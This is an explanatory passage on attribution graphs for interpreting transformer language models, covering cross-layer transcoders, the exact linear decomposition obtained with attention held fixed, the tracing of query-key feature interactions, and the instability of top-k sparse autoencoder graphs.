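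An attribution graph shows how a model's features contribute to one another on a particular text, from the input tokens to the predicted next word. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic developed these graphs in *Circuit Tracing* (2025) and used them to study an 18-layer test model and Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model.

Besides attention, each layer of a transformer has a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a block of neurons that processes each token separately. Ameisen and colleagues trained a replacement for these blocks called a cross-layer transcoder. It resembles an SAE but predicts the MLPs' outputs from their inputs. A feature in one layer can contribute to the outputs of all later layers. When the transcoder replaced the MLPs in an 18-layer model, the most likely next token matched the original model's on about half of a varied set of texts.

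For any single text, they make the copy match the original exactly by adding back whatever the transcoder got wrong. They also record the attention weights and normalisation factors from the original run and hold them fixed. A feature's input, before its threshold, is then an exact sum of separate contributions, for the following reasons:

1. An attention head gives token *i* the sum $\sum_j a_{ij} v_j$. The weights $a_{ij}$ normally depend on the text, but now they are constants, so doubling a value vector $v_j$ exactly doubles its contribution.
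2. Normalisation now divides by a constant.
3. Each active transcoder feature adds a fixed vector multiplied by its activation, and this takes the place of the MLP's own nonlinear calculation.
4. The model adds all these outputs to the token's running vector, and the target feature takes an inner product with that vector. Neither operation mixes the contributions.

If $a_s$ is the activation of source *s* and $w_{s\to t}$ is the combined strength of all direct routes from *s* to target feature *t*, the target's input is

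$$h_t = \sum_s a_s\,w_{s\to t} .$$

The sources are earlier features, the embeddings of the input tokens and the transcoder's errors. Each source contributes the same amount whatever the others do, so there is no need to average along a path, as in integrated gradients, or over different orders, as in Shapley values.

A word can contribute directly or through a chain of other features. To add up the chains, Ameisen and colleagues make all the contributions positive, scale them so that each target's inputs sum to 1, and put them in a matrix *A*. The total influence is

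$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I - A)^{-1} - I ,$$

where $A^2$ covers chains of two steps, $A^3$ chains of three, and so on. As with the CLIP maps, the total loses the sign of a word's influence.

The errors also cut some of the chains short, because they contribute to later features but have no inputs of their own. In one example graph, 61 percent of the influence on the output could be traced back to input tokens. In another, the prompt was a request for malware disguised with scrambled capitals and misspellings. Almost all the nodes on the disguised words were errors, so the researchers could not trace the features behind the model's refusal to particular words.

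### What fixed attention leaves out

Haiku completes the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The attribution graph traces this answer to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show why the model attended to that word, although the obvious reason is that it follows "Aunt".

A toy example shows how attribution can miss a word that affects the attention weights. Suppose an attention head at the second "Aunt" gives a weight of 0.9 to "Sally", which has a value of 10, and 0.1 to another word, which has a value of 2. A feature that reads the head's output receives 9 + 0.2 = 9.2. If the weights are treated as fixed, "Sally" gets almost all the credit and the first "Aunt" gets none. But suppose that replacing the first "Aunt" with "Doctor" lowers the weight on "Sally" to 0.2 and raises the other word's weight to 0.8. The feature then receives 2 + 1.6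 = 3.6, less than half of its original input, so the first "Aunt" mattered even though the original contributions added up exactly without it. AttnLRP avoids this particular omission by passing part of the relevance through the attention weights.

Ameisen and colleagues found that the missing information made their graphs essentially useless for many texts. When Haiku answered a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traced the model's answer, "B", to the letter B in the list of options, but did not show how the model recognised 1945 as the right year.

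Ameisen and colleagues tested the graphs by changing features and measuring the results. Across pairs of features, the predicted influence of the earlier feature on the later one had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of switching the earlier one off. After a change to the activations, the copy and the original model responded similarly one layer later, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. The researchers kept the attention weights fixed when testing individual graphs, so those tests couldn't detect a word's influence on attention.

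### Tracing why a token attracts attention

Four months later, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the graphs to cover attention. Before softmax, a head's match between a querying token with vector $x_q$ and an earlier token with vector $x_k$ is $x_q^\top W_{QK}\, x_k$, where $W_{QK}$ combines the head's query and key weights. If SAE features with directions $f_s$ and $f_t$ make up the two vectors, the match splits into one term for each pair of features:

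$$x_q^\top W_{QK}\, x_k = \sum_{s,t} a_s\, a_t\; f_s^\top W_{QK} f_t + \text{terms for offsets and errors}.$$

Each term requires a feature at both tokens, like the AND unit in the first section. Scoring pairs preserves this dependence, which a single score per word would lose. But the number of terms grows with the square of the number of features.

For "Aunt Sally", the pairs show two steps. At the first "Sally", features for first names match features for titles such as "Aunt" or "Mr.", so the model copies "Aunt" to the "Sally" token. At the second "Aunt", several heads then attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When Kamath and colleagues stopped these heads from matching the "name of an aunt or uncle" features at "Sally", Haiku stopped repeating the name and predicted typical aunts' names instead. This intervention changes the attention, so it tests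 the part of the explanation that the first graphs omitted.

The researchers had to alter 3 to 10 percent of the heads to get this effect, and they attribute the need for so many to other heads compensating. When they held the attention of all the other heads fixed, they had to alter fewer than half as many. For the multiple-choice question, heads attend to a "correct answer" feature, and moving that feature to another option changed Haiku's answer. Because of errors in the graph, the researchers could not see how the model computed the feature.

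The method explains the match between two tokens, but the attention weight also depends on the matches with all the other tokens, because the weights must sum to one. Kamath and colleagues can inspect those matches by hand but don't have an automatic way to find the ones that matter. They also left the effect of word order for later work. They replaced the transcoders with SAEs in every layer, so contributions through the MLPs are no longer exactly linear. In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (February 2026), Lee, Belinkov and colleagues still described a lack of tools for explaining why a model attends to a particular token. They proposed dividing the space in which queries and keys interact into a few interpretable parts.

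### How stable the graphs are

Even with attention fixed, a small change can alter which features are active, but an attribution graph assumes that the same features stay active. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, studied SAEs that keep only the *k* highest-scoring features at each token and set the rest to zero.

Suppose *k* is 2 and three features score 5, 3 and 2.9, so the first two are active. If a change in an earlier layer lowers the second score to 2.8, the third feature replaces the second in the top two. The second feature's activation drops from 3 to 0, and the third's jumps from 0 to 2.9. The graph predicts only a slight fall in the second feature's activation.

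Li switched off one feature at a time in small language models from the Pythia family and examined the SAE in the next layer. The set of active features in that SAE changed in 74 to 89 percent of cases. When it did, the features that switched on or off accounted for an average of 73 to 84 percent of the squared change in activations. Reducing a feature by a tenth changed the set in 19 to 25 percent of cases. SAEs with an ordinary ReLU were much less affected, since their features switch on and off gradually.

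Li's remedy, the margin graph, applies the predicted change to every feature's score and then selects the top *k* again. For one pair of layers in Pythia-70M, this reduced the median error from 0.739 to 0.121, where 0 is a perfect prediction and 1 is no better than predicting no change. The more accurate activations, however, were worse at predicting the model's choice between singular and plural verbs. When Li converted them back into the model's own activations, the features that entered and left the top *k* produced a larger change than actually occurred. Some of the instability therefore comes more from the SAE's description of the model than from the model itself.

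Other work has found that graphs vary in detail but share a common core. *CircuitSteer* (2026) built graphs for two behaviours of Gemma 2 2B, then rebuilt them from a new sample of texts. Of all the connections found, 58 percent appeared both times for one behaviour and 77 percent for the other. The overall directions computed from the graphs were much more alike, with cosine similarities of 0.90 and 0.97. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) compared graphs for the same concept across 100 texts. The features that best predicted the concept appeared 6 to 21 times as often as a random feature, although the outer parts of the graphs differed.

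Li changed features rather than words, but replacing a word also shifts the scores in later layers and can push features across the cutoff. If a graph indicates that a particular word drove a feature, it is therefore worth checking this by replacing the word and rerunning the whole model, which recomputes both the attention and the set of active features. For the numbers of interventions Li timed, exact reruns were also faster than using the margin graph.
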